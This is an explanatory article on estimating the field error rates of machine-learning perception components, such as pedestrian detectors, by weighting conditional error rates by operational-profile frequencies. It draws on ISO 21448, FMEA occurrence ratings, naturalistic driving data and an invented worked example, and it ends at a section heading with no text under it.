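# Estimating field error rates of machine-learning components from test results and condition frequencies

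## Why a test-set error rate differs from the error rate in use

A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system, and it learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A typical one marks the pedestrians in camera images. Its developers measure its performance on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they kept out of training. They run the component on every example, compare each output with the label, and divide the number of wrong outputs by the number of examples to get the test error rate.

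People deciding whether to deploy a component usually want to know its field error rate, which is its error rate on the inputs it meets in use. There is no reason to expect the test-set error rate to match the field error rate unless the test set contains easy and hard inputs in roughly the proportions that occur in use.

The proportions matter so much because most such components stop changing once training ends. The same image produces the same answer every time, so errors don't occur at random the way resistor burnouts do. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, bases a definition of failure on this fact. The component always gets a given input right or always gets it wrong, so the only randomness is in which input comes next. The failure probability is then the long-run share of wrong answers when inputs arrive as often as they do in use. A detector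 therefore has a failure probability only for a particular place and pattern of use. If rain makes its task harder, the same detector has a higher failure probability in a wet city than in a dry one.

A modest mismatch between the error rates in testing and in use can greatly increase how often a system fails. Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns the crew when a taxiing plane approaches a No Entry sign. The detector examines twelve images, and the system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. The safety objective allows two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, from which Pai derives that the detector may miss the sign in at most 10% of single images. At 10%, the formula gives about 0.5 missed signs per 10,000 operations. At 20%, the same formula gives about 39, nearly twenty times the objective. Pai treats the twelve images as independent, which consecutive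 views of one sign probably are not, so the steepness of the rise is more informative than the exact figures. A detector could therefore pass on a test set with too few difficult images and still miss its objective by a wide margin in use. Pai accepts the test result as an estimate only if the test data are representative, and adds that the exact distribution of inputs may be unknown.

A rate also needs a suitable denominator. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analyse 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. The four companies involved rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. Pan and colleagues conclude that a failure count without a record of exposure is not a rate. They also hold that average benchmark accuracy measures capability, whereas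 a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions.

### What an occurrence rating asks for

Safety engineers often need the field error rate for a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, a team lists the ways each part of a product can fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. The team then scores every entry from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence, and how poorly existing checks would detect the problem. It multiplies the three scores to help decide what to work on.

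The occurrence rating scores how often the team expects the failure. *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a quick-reference card from 1997, revised in 2002, bases it on failures per thousand vehicles or items over the design life. One failure per thousand is rated a 4, ten a 7, twenty an 8, and a hundred or more a 10. Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain* defines the rating as the likelihood that a failure mode and its cause will be present in the item, also over the design life for a design FMEA.

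A test error rate can't be read directly as a rating on this scale, even if the test set matches use perfectly, because the scale is based on how many vehicles fail over their lives, while the test error rate is per image or encounter. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and a car approaches a thousand pedestrians before it is scrapped. Reading 1% as ten per thousand would give a rating of 7. But the car will miss ten pedestrians on average, and almost every car of its kind will miss at least one, so the rating is 10 if each miss counts as a failure. The summary table in Pan and colleagues' adaptation of FMEA to AI systems has columns for causes, warning signals and controls but none for occurrence.

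### From triggering condition to hazardous behaviour

A vehicle can behave dangerously even when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases for road vehicles under the term "safety of the intended functionality". A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 describes a chain of cause and effect, and its terms recur throughout the literature on testing perception components.

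The chain starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. If the insufficiency lies in one element of the vehicle, such as the perception component, it first causes an "output insufficiency", for instance a pedestrian missing from the detector's output. That faulty output, alone or in combination with others, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. Harm occurs only if someone is also in danger and nobody regains control in time.

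ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the functional insufficiency is the low accuracy of the system's perception. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that meets a kind of sign that requires a stop but was absent from its training data. The perception component could make two errors that a plain test error rate counts equally. It could fail to recognise the sign, in which case the car may drive on, or confuse it with another sign that requires a stop, in which case the car stops anyway.

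In this model, an error occurs only when a triggering condition and a weakness in the component are both present. The error's frequency in use therefore depends on how often the condition arises and how often the component fails when it does. The simplest correction multiplies these two quantities. Not every circumstance that looks difficult is a triggering condition, and ISO reserves the phrase "potential triggering condition" for circumstances whose effect on the system nobody has yet established.

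The conditions that matter are mainly those inside the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions under which the maker intends the system to function. An ODD can restrict places, times of day, weather, traffic and the vehicle's own speed. ISO's definition covers which conditions are included but not how frequent they are, so an ODD may include night and rain without specifying how much of either the vehicle will meet. Abrecht and colleagues also separate the ODD from the "ODD distribution", which is how common each condition within it is, whereas Pai treats a careful account of input probabilities as a key requirement when defining an ODD. Under ISO's definition, two vehicles can share an ODD and have quite different field error rates.

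### Test sets that do not resemble use

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, observe that ISO 21448 requires datasets to be good approximations of the real world but gives no practical guidance on how to collect them. Their own method instead aims to expose defects, as good tests do in software testing, so they define a good test dataset as one that contains inputs that are problematic for the component. Testers measure, for example, how many combinations of conditions the data cover, add examples where coverage falls short, and favour additions on which the component does worse. A falling score therefore means that the method is working, and scores fell in trials with a stop-sign recogniser and a component that finds railway tracks in images.

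This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the error rate in use, because the rate on such a set depends on how hard the testers looked for trouble. Sahu and Carlan do consider real-world frequency when discussing coverage measures, which may call for improbable scenes such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They would filter these suggestions by how likely the scene is and how hard it is to obtain.

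The ACDC driving dataset is a good test set whose mix of conditions was not intended to match use. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) created it for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. Its extended version has 5,509 annotated images. Of these, 4,006 show bad conditions: 1,000 fog, 1,006 night, 1,000 rain and 1,000 snow. The other 1,503 were taken in clear weather during the day. Fog thus makes up about 18% of the dataset. By contrast, Sakaridis and colleagues found fog in only 23 of 10,000 annotated images from BDD100K, a general driving dataset. BDD100K doesn't measure how common fog is in real traffic either, but few drivers spend close to 18% of their time in fog.

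The equal split is only part of the difference. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only video in which the bad condition was intense, then picked images by hand for complexity and variety, so ACDC's rain is harder than average rain. Each bad-weather recording also contains only one type of adversity, so the foggy, rainy and snowy drives took place by day. The dataset therefore has no rain at night, which any car in a wet climate will meet, and changing the proportions of the existing images cannot add it. The camera position also varied. It was in front of the windscreen at night and in normal conditions, and behind it in fog, rain and snow.

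The ACDC dataset is meant to show how models trained in good weather cope with bad weather. HRNet, a segmentation network trained on the clear-weather street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset, scores 80.4% on Cityscapes, but 44.8% on ACDC's rain images and 20.6% on its night images. These scores are mean "intersection over union", which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions; 100% is perfect. HRNet scores 35.3% on ACDC's four bad conditions together, but this figure would change with a different mix of the four. Researchers still pair the two datasets. *ICM* (2026), on adapting models to adverse weather, uses Cityscapes as the labelled clear-weather source and ACDC as the target. Neither dataset was designed to sample the conditions a particular fleet would meet, so a score on either is weak evidence of how a network would perform in that fleet.

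ACDC makes a component look worse than it would in ordinary driving, but a test set that makes it look better is more dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues warn that when a test set has many large, unobstructed objects, the average hides performance on the hard cases. More generally, they say that a mismatch between test data and the conditions of use makes it impossible to estimate field performance accurately.

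Their paper revises a list of safety concerns that some of them had published in 2020, in which a single item covered the worry that the data distribution approximates the real world poorly. The revision splits that item into four:

- Developers can specify the ODD only coarsely, since nobody can list every relevant property of the world.
- A finite sample covers an open world incompletely, above all its rare events.
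- Imbalances in the data, and choices such as where to record, can bias what the component learns.
- The development data can come from a different domain than the data in use, because of other regions and weather or because of other cameras and image processing.

The division is useful because the remedies differ. If the test set has too little night driving, an engineer who knows how much occurs in use can reweight the results to match. Reweighting cannot correct for a condition that nobody recorded, or for a camera that renders the same scene differently than the test camera did. Abrecht and colleagues treat change over time as a further concern. Electric scooters, for example, appeared on the streets after many detection datasets were collected, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally label the rider a pedestrian.

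### A pedestrian detector as running example

The following example and its figures are invented. A company tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 encounters, each an occasion when the vehicle approaches a pedestrian and the detector must respond. An encounter counts as one miss if the detector fails to report the pedestrian in time, however many images the failure spans. The example leaves out false alarms.

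The company sorts the encounters by light and weather into four cells. Each cell is one combination of conditions, and the cells don't overlap. A cell's conditional error rate is the share of its encounters that the detector misses. The last column gives the mix of encounters that the company's vehicles meet in use, which we assume is known for now.

| Cell | Test encounters | Misses | Conditional error rate | Share of test set | Share in use |
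|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day-dry | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% | 70% | 60% |
| Day-rain | 1,500 | 30 | 2% | 15% | 6% |
| Night-dry | 1,300 | 39 | 3% | 13% | 29% |
| Night-rain | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 124 | 1.24% | 100% | 100% |

The detector missed pedestrians in 124 of 10,000 test encounters, an error rate of 1.24%. That rate is correct for the test set, where 70% of encounters took place on dry days and only 2% on rainy nights. The detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians on dry days and 10% on rainy nights.

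It is hard to tell from one condition at a time whether the test was harsher or milder than use. Rain accounts for 17% of encounters in the test and 11% in use, which suggests the test was harsher. Night accounts for 15% of encounters in the test and 34% in use, which suggests it was milder. Looking at rain and time of day together resolves the apparent conflict. The extra rain in the test set is all daytime rain, while rain at night, where the detector does worst, is two and a half times as common in use as in the test.

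## Operational profiles and where their frequencies come from

The last column of the pedestrian detector's table gave the mix of encounters that the company's vehicles have in use. Software engineers call a list of situations with their probabilities or rates of occurrence an operational profile. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories introduced the concept with two co-authors in 1987. Musa wrote in *The Operational Profile* (1996) that its original purpose was to make software tests as realistic as possible, so that their reliability figures would reflect real use.

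### What a profile contains

*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) defines the operational profile, for software that performs distinct tasks, as the complete set of a system's operations with their probabilities of occurrence. An operation is a major task that the system carries out for someone, such as forwarding a fax call. Engineers find how often each operation occurs, then divide each rate by the total rate. If a system performs operation A 900 times an hour and operation B 100 times, the profile is 90% A and 10% B. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so leaving out an operation makes all the others look more common than they are.

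Musa and Williams use the same 90/10 split to show why the profile matters. Each operation has ten faults, each fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the team has ten hours. If the team divides its time evenly, five faults remain in each operation, and the average weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, the weighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Ten faults remain in both cases, but users will encounter them much less often in the second.

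A pedestrian detector has only one operation in this sense, because it is always looking for pedestrians, and only the picture varies. Musa and Ackerman's *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989) defines the profile as a specification of the program's inputs and their relative frequencies, which suits the detector better. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, describe the profile as a probability distribution over the input space, the set of all inputs the software might receive. They want "input" to include everything that affects the result, so that the same input always produces the same output. Pai's definition of failure is based on the same premise.

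Nobody can assign a probability to every possible camera image, so engineers group the images into cells and estimate a probability for each cell. The grouping discards detail. In the running example, the 5% for rainy nights could be mostly drizzle or mostly downpours.

### How it differs from related terms

An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions in which a system may operate, and an operational profile gives the frequency of each condition within those limits. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the first requirement on test cases is that they cover all essential scenarios in the ODD. A test set can cover rainy nights with a handful of examples, whether the fleet will encounter ten such nights a year or a hundred.

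A mission profile is closer to an operational profile. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) defines a mission profile as a simplified representation of the conditions a vehicle component is exposed to over its life, such as temperature, operating times, speeds and road types. Highway driving is one mission profile in the model and city driving could be another, each with its own probability. The full set of mission profiles, with their probabilities and the mix of conditions inside each, would amount to an operational profile.

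"Exposure" to conditions that make a mistake dangerous is easy to confuse with the "occurrence" of triggering conditions, which bring the mistake on. In ISO 26262, exposure is the likelihood of being in a situation where a given dangerous behaviour could do harm, and engineers rate it in classes from E0 to E4. ISO 21448 uses the same classes to rate hazards, but its analysis of causes also requires the frequency of triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, sort the conditions of a scenario by whether they change what the system senses and whether they affect the harm. For a camera-based system, a stopped car ahead does both, the car's colour affects only the image, and a slippery road affects only the harm.

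A risk estimate depends on how often two conditions coincide. Suppose a car meets fog on 1% of its kilometres and a stopped vehicle on 1%. If the two are independent, they coincide on 0.01% of kilometres. But fog may well cause queues, in which case the true figure is higher.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers can always identify the triggering conditions of a neural network. A miss may come from image noise, or from a general look of the scene that is hard to describe. They argue that engineers can estimate safety without knowing the cause, by dividing the expected conditions into groups, measuring the error rate in each and finding out how common each group is. On this view, the detector's four cells are valid even if something other than rain or darkness causes the misses, provided that the error rate and the frequency refer to the same group.

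### The counting unit

A frequency also has to be counted in the same unit as the error rate it multiplies. Musa and Ackerman count failures against execution time, because a program can fail only while it is running. Musa and Williams also allow "natural" units such as telephone calls or transactions. Strigini and Littlewood recommend a unit against which the failure rate is roughly constant. For a safety system that acts only when called on, that unit is the demand, meaning a single call on the system.

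A pedestrian to be detected is a demand in this sense, so misses per encounter is a sensible rate. False alarms are better measured per hour or per kilometre, because a detector can report a pedestrian on an empty road, where there is no encounter to count.

The share of rain can differ a lot between units. The invented figures below describe 1,000 hours of driving by the company's vehicles, and the encounters match the profile in the running example.

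| | Hours | Kilometres | Pedestrian encounters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dry | 800 | 24,000 | 8,900 |
| Rain | 200 | 4,000 | 1,100 |
| Rain's share | 20% | 14% | 11% |

The vehicles average 30 km/h in dry weather and 20 km/h in rain, so rain accounts for a smaller share of kilometres than of hours. Its share of encounters with pedestrians is smaller still, because fewer people walk in the rain.

Of the 1,100 rainy encounters, 600 take place by day, when the detector misses 2%, and 500 at night, when it misses 10%. That makes 12 + 50 = 62 misses, or 5.6% of rainy encounters. Multiplying 5.6% by rain's share of encounters, 11%, and by all 10,000 encounters gives the same 62 misses. Using rain's share of hours instead would give about 113 misses, and using its share of kilometres would give about 81.

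Hours are still usable if the engineer also knows the number of encounters per hour of rain. In this example there are 5.5, so 200 rainy hours yield 1,100 encounters. Applying the fleet's overall average of ten per hour would overstate that count. A condition's share of hours can also understate its share of encounters. For example, a taxi fleet that works outside bars at closing time may meet more pedestrians per hour at night than by day.

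### Why one missed frame is seldom a failure

Test results for detectors are often given per frame, meaning a single camera image or sensor scan. Frames are a poor unit for assessing safety because a detector that misses an obstacle in one frame usually has another chance a fraction of a second later. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore look for hazardous error patterns, which specify how many errors within what period are enough to make the vehicle behave dangerously.

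The analysis works backwards from the collision. In its example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). It would normally brake gently for 15 seconds and stop five metres short. At ten frames a second, the approach takes 150 frames. In the model, a loss of detection interrupts the braking, and the car then brakes harder to compensate. By the equations of motion, a collision is possible only if the interruptions add up to almost two seconds. The system must therefore miss at least 19 of the 150 frames, however they are spread, for any collision to occur, and at least 36 for one in the highest severity class.

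Most systems also have a tracker, which carries objects over from one frame to the next to bridge short gaps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima included one when they checked their method against complete driving software in a detailed simulator. With parameters fitted to that software, the method predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe, nine of them because of the tracker. They ran 100 simulations for each of several longer gaps. A gap of 23 frames caused no collisions, 24 frames caused a collision in 17% of runs, and 27 frames caused one in every run. The prediction was conservative, mainly because they assumed that the car accelerates as hard as it can while the obstacle is missing. These thresholds apply to one scenario, and a different speed or braking policy would change them.

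For the simulated approach, the important number is the probability of missing at least 24 of 56 consecutive frames, the time the car needs to stop. The average miss rate per frame doesn't determine this probability. If a detector misses 10% of frames and each frame is an independent trial, it will miss at least 24 of 56 in fewer than one approach in a billion. If it instead never recognises one vehicle in ten, perhaps because of an unusual shape, and always recognises the rest, its average miss rate is still 10%, but it will miss at least 24 frames in one approach in ten. Successive frames of the same object look much alike, so they shouldn't be treated as independent. Strigini and Littlewood similarly advise that when a control system's successive sensor readings are strongly correlated, testers often need to treat a long stretch of them as a single input. The running example does this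 by counting misses per encounter.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima then multiply the probability of the pattern under given conditions by the rate at which those conditions occur, for instance per kilometre:

rate of the pattern = P(pattern | conditions) × rate of the conditions

If a car approaches a stationary vehicle in fog once in 10,000 km, and the detector produces the hazardous pattern in 1% of those approaches, the pattern will occur about once in a million kilometres. Adding up such rates over all the groups of conditions would give the overall rate.

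### From perception errors to collisions per hour

Oboril and colleagues take a shorter route, which leaves out how errors are spread over time. Their quantity of interest is the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. A collision requires a perception error and a traffic situation in which that error is dangerous, so they multiply the two:

collisions per hour = perception errors per hour × probability of being in a dangerous situation

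They apply this to German highways, using HighD, a set of drone recordings of ordinary traffic. A situation counts as dangerous if the car ahead is braking, or if the following car is closing in on it and could reach it within five seconds. The probabilities depend on speed:

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% |
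| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives 19.9%, so about one severe perception error in five would lead to a collision. Oboril and colleagues estimate from accident statistics that human drivers on German highways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours, and they set a safety goal of one in a million hours. To meet that goal, the perception system may make at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe errors per hour, or one in 200,000 hours.

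They summarise this requirement as an error rate below 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, where the unit is again hours, not frames. At five frames a second, one miss in 200,000 hours is one missed frame in 3.6 billion.

The result assumes that the planning software makes no dangerous errors of its own, that the car only follows other cars in its lane at 80 to 180 km/h, that false alarms are negligible, and that the miss rate is the same at every speed. Oboril and colleagues defend the last assumption for distances within the sensor's range, which should be long enough for any speed at which the car ought to be driving.

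I find two further assumptions harder to accept.

The first assumption is that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain could plausibly make both more likely, and if misses were twice as common in dangerous situations as on average, the collision rate would be double the estimate. The second assumption is that every frame is a new situation, so one miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses of five frames each. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that the two cases differ in practice and plan to model duration in later work.

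Their own test shows how much the second assumption matters. They ran PointPillars, an academic detector for laser-scanner data, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the company Lyft, because no large enough highway dataset was public. The detector had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a miss gives about 12 misses per hour, and the model then predicts a collision every 0.4 hours. Counting the misses as three events gives about two per hour, and the same formula predicts a collision every 2.3 hours.

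### Sources of frequencies

Musa and Williams advise engineers to look first for field data from an earlier release or a similar system, then for logs and business records, and to use estimates only if there is nothing else. For road vehicles, the main sources are fleet logs, weather records, travel surveys and naturalistic driving studies.

**Fleet logs** come closest to what the calculation needs, since a vehicle can record the conditions of each encounter. BMW used fleet data in this way for a traffic-jam driving system. But a log covers only the places, hours and weather in which the fleet already drives, and an operator that suspends service in heavy rain will record little of it. If the log relies on the detector to count pedestrians, the detector's misses also distort the frequencies. In the running example, the detector misses 50 of every 500 encounters on rainy nights, so the log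 would contain only 450 of them, and the apparent share of rainy nights would fall from 5% to 4.6%.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025)

 publishes shares of driving conditions of the kind a profile needs. Its dataset follows a distribution derived from real-world driving, and *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports about 84% of the data from daytime, 9% from night and 7% from twilight. Road surfaces were dry in 70% of the data, wet in 25%, and covered in snow or ice in 5%. These are shares of recorded data, which is nearer to a share of hours than of encounters. A wet road also isn't the same as falling rain, since roads stay wet after the rain stops. And the figures treat light and road surface separately. If the two were independent, 2.25% of the data would show wet roads at night, but the published shares are compatible with anything from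 none to 9%.

Outsiders usually get less data than this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) takes its exposure figures from Waymo's published mileage milestones, which total 170.7 million miles without a human driver in four metropolitan areas through December 2025. It leaves out Waymo's crashes in other cities, such as Miami, because reliable mileage figures were not available for them. Such mileage totals can be used to calculate a crash rate per mile, but not separate rates for rain or darkness, because they don't show how many miles were driven in those conditions.

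Weather records are long, public and available for most places, but they may count an hour with five minutes of rain as a rainy hour, and they describe the weather at a station whether or not anyone is driving. Astronomical tables of darkness also cover hours when few people drive. The sun is below the horizon for nearly half the hours of a year, but night and twilight made up 16% of the driving data above. Using the calendar share would therefore overstate darkness about threefold for driving of that kind.

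Travel surveys partly correct for this because they record when and how far people travelled. Combining the answers with sunset times gives the share of travel in the dark. However, respondents forget short trips and round their departure times, and household surveys provide little information about taxi or delivery fleets. Converting the surveyed distances into encounters with pedestrians also requires a figure for pedestrians met per kilometre.

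Naturalistic driving studies record ordinary traffic, so researchers can count specific events in the data. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2022) defines exposure as the expected number of times a scenario occurs per hour of driving, and estimates it by counting scenarios in recorded data. The paper studies three kinds of scenario: a leading vehicle that slows down, a vehicle that cuts in, and the approach to a slower vehicle. Its summary gives results derived from the counts, but not the hourly counts themselves. For example, the chance of a cut-in closer than 0.81 metres during an hour's drive is below 1%.

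That limit corresponds to about one such event in 100 hours, but the study had only 63 hours of data, so the limit is based partly on a curve fitted to milder cut-ins. De Gelder and Op den Camp note that lower limits would need more data, and that the recordings must match the ODD for the estimates to hold. Matching the ODD is a problem for HighD too, since camera drones are of little use in rain or at night. HighD's drivers are also human, and an automated car may keep different distances.

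HighD may be too small even for ordinary highway traffic. Oboril and colleagues found that its speed distribution kept changing considerably with each recording they added, and concluded that the dataset doesn't sufficiently represent German highway driving. They put the probability of a situation in which a miss matters at 19.9%, but cite an earlier naturalistic study that put it at around 45%. The two studies may define such situations differently. Using 45% in the formula lowers the permitted rate of severe misses from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for a target of a million hours between collisions.

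## Multiplying condition frequency by conditional error rate

An engineer can estimate the field error rate by multiplying each cell's frequency in use by the detector's error rate in that cell, then adding up the products. For the pedestrian detector, the result is 1.79%, compared with 1.24% on the test set.

### The weighted sum and its premises

The calculation follows from the law of total probability. Every miss happens in exactly one cell, so the probability of a miss is the sum, over all cells, of the probability that an encounter falls in the cell and ends in a miss. That joint probability equals the probability of the cell times the probability of a miss within it:

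P(miss) = sum over all cells of P(cell) × P(miss | cell)

| Cell | Share in use | Conditional error rate | Product | Misses per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day-dry | 60% | 0.5% | 0.30% | 30 |
| Day-rain | 6% | 2% | 0.12% | 12 |
| Night-dry | 29% | 3% | 0.87% | 87 |
| Night-rain | 5% | 10% | 0.50% | 50 |
| All | 100% | | 1.79% | 179 |

Nearly half the misses come from dry nights. The detector does much worse on rainy nights, but dry nights are almost six times as common. Halving the error rate on dry nights would therefore prevent about 44 misses per 10,000 encounters, compared with 25 for halving it on rainy nights. At the fleet's average of ten encounters an hour, an error rate of 1.79% means one miss about every five and a half hours of driving.

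The sum equals the true field error rate if four premises hold:

1. The cells cover every encounter that the vehicles meet in use.
2. No encounter belongs to more than one cell.
3. Within each cell, the detector has the same error rate in use as in the test.
4. The engineer knows each cell's share of encounters in use.

The formula needs only the first two. The other two let the engineer use a measured error rate and a measured frequency in it. Measurement adds uncertainty, since the 10% for rainy nights comes from only 200 test encounters. The error rate within a cell can also change if its encounters differ from those in the test, for example because the rain is heavier.

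The engineer who defines the cells controls whether they overlap. Overlap is still a common mistake, because hazard analyses tend to list conditions one by one, with separate lines for night, rain and low sun.

### Counting the same encounter twice

Suppose the engineer lists day-dry, night and rain as three separate conditions. Night accounts for 34% of encounters in use, and the detector misses 4.0% of them. Rain accounts for 11%, and the detector misses 5.6%. The products are 0.30% for day-dry, 1.37% for night and 0.62% for rain, which add up to 2.29%.

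The true figure is 1.79%. The difference of 0.50 percentage points arises because the engineer counted rainy nights twice, once under night and again under rain. The mistake is detectable here because the shares of 60%, 34% and 11% add up to 105%. This check doesn't work for a list of rare conditions, because their shares add up to far less than 100% whether or not they overlap.

The engineer would also have trouble finding the two error rates, because the test set's mix of wet and dry nights, and of daytime and nighttime rain, differs from what the fleet encounters. In the test, the detector missed 3.9% of pedestrians at night and 2.9% in rain. With those rates, the total would be 1.96%, which is closer to the truth only because the low rate for rain offsets part of the double count.

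*Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard correction for two overlapping categories, which is to add their risks and subtract the risk of their overlap. Here that gives 2.29% − 0.50% = 1.79%. If the overlap can't be estimated, the paper keeps the uncorrected sum as an upper bound.

The more listed conditions an encounter can meet at once, the further the plain sum can exceed the true rate. If the conditions are night and rain, the sum can be at most twice the true rate, and it reaches that limit only if every miss happens on a rainy night. If ten conditions could all occur together, the sum could be as high as ten times the true rate.

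### Treating conditions as independent

Separate cells avoid the double count, but they require the share of each combination of conditions, and the usual sources often give only the total for each condition. Suppose that 34% of this fleet's encounters take place at night, 11% in rain, and 5% in rain at night. An engineer who knew only the first two figures and multiplied them would get 3.7% for rainy nights, which is too low because the fleet meets proportionally more rain at night than by day.

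The other shares then follow from the totals: 30.3% for dry nights, 7.3% for rainy days and 58.7% for dry days. With these shares the weighted sum is 1.72%, only slightly below the correct 1.79%. To see why the error is so small, note that the totals for night and rain are fixed. Raising the share of rainy nights by one point also raises the share of dry days by one point, and lowers dry nights and rainy days by one point each. The error in the estimate is therefore

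(true share of night-rain − assumed share) × (10% − 3% − 2% + 0.5%)

The first bracket is 1.26 percentage points and the second is 5.5%, so their product is 0.07 points. The second bracket measures how much darkness and rain together raise the error rate beyond the sum of their separate effects. Compared with a dry day, darkness alone adds 2.5 points to the error rate and rain alone adds 1.5. If the two effects added up, the error rate on rainy nights would be 4.5%, the second bracket would be zero, and a wrong share would not affect the estimate.

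If only the totals are known, rainy nights could make up anywhere from 0% to 11% of encounters, so the field error rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 2.1%.

The error from assuming independence becomes large when conditions are rare, tend to occur together, and cause most of the failures in combination. Rainy nights can be at most three times as common as the product of 34% and 11%, since they can't exceed the 11% of encounters that have rain. Two conditions that each occur in 1% of encounters can coincide up to a hundred times as often as their product suggests. Suppose low sun and standing water each occur in 1% of encounters, and the detector fails half the time when both are present and never otherwise. Assuming independence gives an error rate of 0.005%. If the sun often comes out just after a shower, so that the two coincide in 0.5% of encounters, the true rate is 0.25%, fifty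 times as high.

Assuming independence is the more dangerous of the two mistakes because it can make the estimate far too low, whereas double counting always makes it too high. Avoiding the assumption entirely would require measuring the frequency of every combination of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which few companies could measure. One compromise is a Bayesian network, a model that records which conditions influence which others.

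### From a tolerable rate of harm to test hours

The weighted sum estimates only the component's error rate. Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 covers the later part of the chain, from the vehicle's hazardous behaviour to injury. It works backwards, from a tolerable rate of harm to how often the behaviour may occur. All of Annex C is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

The annex factorises the tolerable rate of harm, A_H, as follows:

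A_H = R_HB × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

R_HB is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. E (exposure) is the probability of being in a situation where the behaviour can do harm, C is the probability that nobody can control that situation, and S is the probability that the outcome reaches a given severity.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how the annex sets a benchmark for an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The system must not brake without cause more often, per kilometre driven, than human drivers have rear-end collisions, a rate taken from traffic statistics. This limit is strict, because most unintended braking hurts nobody. The factorisation relaxes it by allowing for cases where no car is close behind, the driver behind reacts in time, or the collision is harmless.

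With invented numbers, suppose society tolerates one injury from unintended braking per 10 million hours, and each of the three probabilities is 0.1. Then one in a thousand unintended brakings causes an injury, so the system is allowed one unintended braking per 10,000 hours.

A second formula turns this rate into test hours:

τ = −ln(1 − α) / R_HB

Here τ is the number of hours the vehicles must drive without an instance of the behaviour, and α is the desired confidence. The formula assumes that instances follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. Under that model, a system with exactly the tolerable rate has probability e^(−R_HB × τ) of driving τ hours without an instance. The formula sets this probability of passing by luck to 1 − α. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the example requires 30,000 hours. Applying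 the formula directly to the injury rate would require 30 million hours.

The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67%, and that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. The formula gives a factor of about 4.2 instead, and 4.6 would fit a starting level of 63%. They point out that if the behaviour occurs during the test, the manufacturer can't just keep driving until the results improve, because that would give an unsafe system extra chances to pass.

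Assuming a constant rate again raises the problem of matching test conditions to conditions of use. If a system brakes without cause mainly in tunnels, 30,000 hours on open roads will reveal little. De Gelder and colleagues tested the Poisson model on simpler events, counting how often per hour a driver meets a braking car, a car cutting in or a slower car ahead. The model fit none of the three sets of counts, which suggests that the rates vary with the road, the driver and the time of day.

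Betschinske and colleagues explain that a later part of the annex, C.6.3.2, applies the product of frequency and conditional error rate to hazardous behaviour, using the rate of a trigger as the frequency. For example, a failure to detect an object can occur only when an object is present. Engineers can estimate the two factors from different data, each with its own margin of error. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the product has at least 95% confidence, because the two chances of being wrong add up to at most 5%.

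Splitting the rate this way can save testing if the trigger is much more common than the behaviour. In an emergency braking system, false predictions of a collision may be common while false braking is rare. Counting the false predictions takes fewer hours than counting false braking, but the engineers still need the probability that a false prediction leads to braking. Betschinske and colleagues discuss estimating this probability by running the new software on recordings from older vehicles. That works only if the older recordings produce the same kinds of false prediction as data from the new vehicle, and the researchers know of no established way to correct for a difference.

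### Three objections and a replacement

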